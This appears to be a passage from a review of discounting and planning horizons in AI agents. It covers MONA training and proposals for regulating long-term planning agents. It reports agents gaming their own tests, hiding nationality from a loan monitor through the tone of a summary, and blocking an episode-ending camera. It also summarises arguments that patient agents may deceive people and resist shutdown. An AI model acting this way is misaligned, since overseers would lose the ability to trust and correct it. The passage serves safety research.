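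The roles that Manakina and colleagues assigned explain much more. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high for agents told to act as children as for agents told to act as adults. When the instructions mentioned neither age nor appetite, nearly all the agents waited. The model seems to have been playing its assigned character, so we learn little about any patience of its own. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that future-oriented prompts led reasoning models to choose later rewards. Steering a model's internal activations can also change its choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used this method to multiply the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but slightly stronger steering degraded the model's writing.

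A prompt can state an agent's discount factor. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for agents that bargain over supply contracts on behalf of a firm, and distinguishes the agents' patience from the firm's. A round of bargaining between models takes seconds, while the firm's delays come from things like human review. An agent that discounts by 10% per round would accept a deal worth nearly 10% less to finish one round sooner, although the firm loses almost nothing by waiting a few seconds.

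### From stated preferences to behaviour

Answers about hypothetical rewards may not predict what a model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers on 15 choice tasks with their play in three games about shared resources. The models gave another player's money about as much weight as their own in the choice tasks, but almost none in the games. Preferences inferred from one game still helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour was not arbitrary.

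Abels and colleagues also explain that behaviour alone is hard to interpret, because a model that contributes little to a common fund may be selfish, may discount the later benefits, or may not have planned beyond the current round. Their method estimates these explanations together, because assuming perfect planning could make a planning failure look like a preference.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models directly to make an effort produced the better version 76.8% of the time. These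 experiments give good reason to doubt that a discount rate from a questionnaire would govern an agent's behavior during a long task, although neither was about time.

### Low discount factors and short episodes

If patience makes agents harder to control, designers could train agents with short horizons, most simply by lowering γ. At γ = 0, an agent that actually maximises discounted reward would give up nothing to prevent shutdown. But Thornley remarks that impatience also makes agents less useful.

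Another way to shorten an agent's horizon is to end the episode early and count every reward before the end in full. This gives a sharp cut-off, whereas a discounting agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond its effective horizon. The agent must be unable to affect the rewards of later episodes, or the algorithm may reinforce actions that increase rewards after the cut-off.

A fixed end date keeps the agent's plans consistent, unlike the moving window in Lattimore and Hutter's example, but consequences matter less and less to the agent as the date approaches.

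### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to keep some foresight while removing the incentive for long schemes. Training optimises each action only for the reward that immediately follows it, which is equivalent to γ = 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can learn a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

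MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for undesired behaviour through several steps that only work together. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may still try to fool the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing by preparing to fool the overseer later.

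They tested the method in three environments:

- In a programming task, a language model first wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code then did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on the training reward but did better on the thorough tests.
- In a loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor missed it. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
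- In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. A far-sighted agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The grid-world agent was a planner, so the horizon was a property of the agent itself. Without a discount, the second box is worth up to 100 extra steps, so an agent with a long enough horizon gains by blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and found a range in which the agent did the task properly, below which it could fail and above which it cheated. A one-step horizon was enough when the approval signal was accurate, but the agent needed a longer one to do well when the signal was noisy.

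The overseer's judgement must be independent. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back. This is unsurprising given Pitis' result about rewriting rewards. If we add to each immediate reward the best discounted value available afterwards, an agent with γ = 0 follows the same policy as a far-sighted one. MONA is safer than ordinary training only to the extent that the overseer's estimate leaves out the value of schemes the overseer would not endorse.

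The evidence is encouraging but limited. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step cheating, such as hard-coding the expected test results. They did not recommend it for early-2025 systems because they thought better monitoring was enough.

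### Objections to short horizons

One worry about shortening an agent's horizon is that useful work takes patience. *Dr. Kernel*'s result with γ = 0 supports this, though that experiment removed the credit for later improvements without replacing it. In MONA, approval replaces some of the lost foresight, but not foresight that the overseer lacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took one of its moves for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with human approval would probably never learn to play that move. The loss in performance is largest on tasks where an agent could outperform people, so developers have a commercial reason to avoid the method.

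A more serious objection is that short-horizon training may not produce short-horizon goals. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Baronio and colleagues' model used twice as many turns as its training episodes contained. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning. If other parts of training give a model a character with long-term aims, it may pursue them anyway. Turner's argument therefore weakens the case for short horizons as well as the case for fearing long ones. A low γ removes one source of far-sighted scheming, but developers would still have to test how the finished agent behaves over long periods.

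Impatience also creates dangers. An agent with γ = 0.9 will accept a loss of up to about 37,000 a hundred steps away in return for a gain of 1 now, compared with a loss of less than 3 for an agent with γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent that manages a chemical plant might skip maintenance or dump waste, and a penalty that arrives after the damage appears would have to be enormous to deter it. An overseer can penalise such actions immediately, as in MONA, but only by foreseeing the damage. Low patience is therefore safest where harm shows up quickly or where people already understand the slow harms well.

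### Regulating long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent that plans over long periods has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity. They also think that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

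The earlier shutdown calculations support part of this argument, though patience alone does not make an agent dangerous.

Deciding which systems the rule covers is harder. A limit on γ would be easy to evade, because a developer can rewrite the rewards so that a low-γ agent behaves like a patient one. It would also misclassify real systems. At γ = 0.4, Baronio and colleagues' model would count as very short-sighted, while a model trained to write a single response without discounting would count as perfectly patient. A developer could also evade a limit on episode length by training a model on short tasks and then running it in a loop for weeks. Controls on computing resources don't require measuring γ or episode length, but they also restrict capable systems that don't plan far ahead.

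*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously instead. A regulator can observe these more easily than an agent's goals or discount factor. But they are an imperfect guide to planning, because a thermostat acts on its own for years without planning, and an agent with a long-term plan may need to take only a few actions before someone notices.
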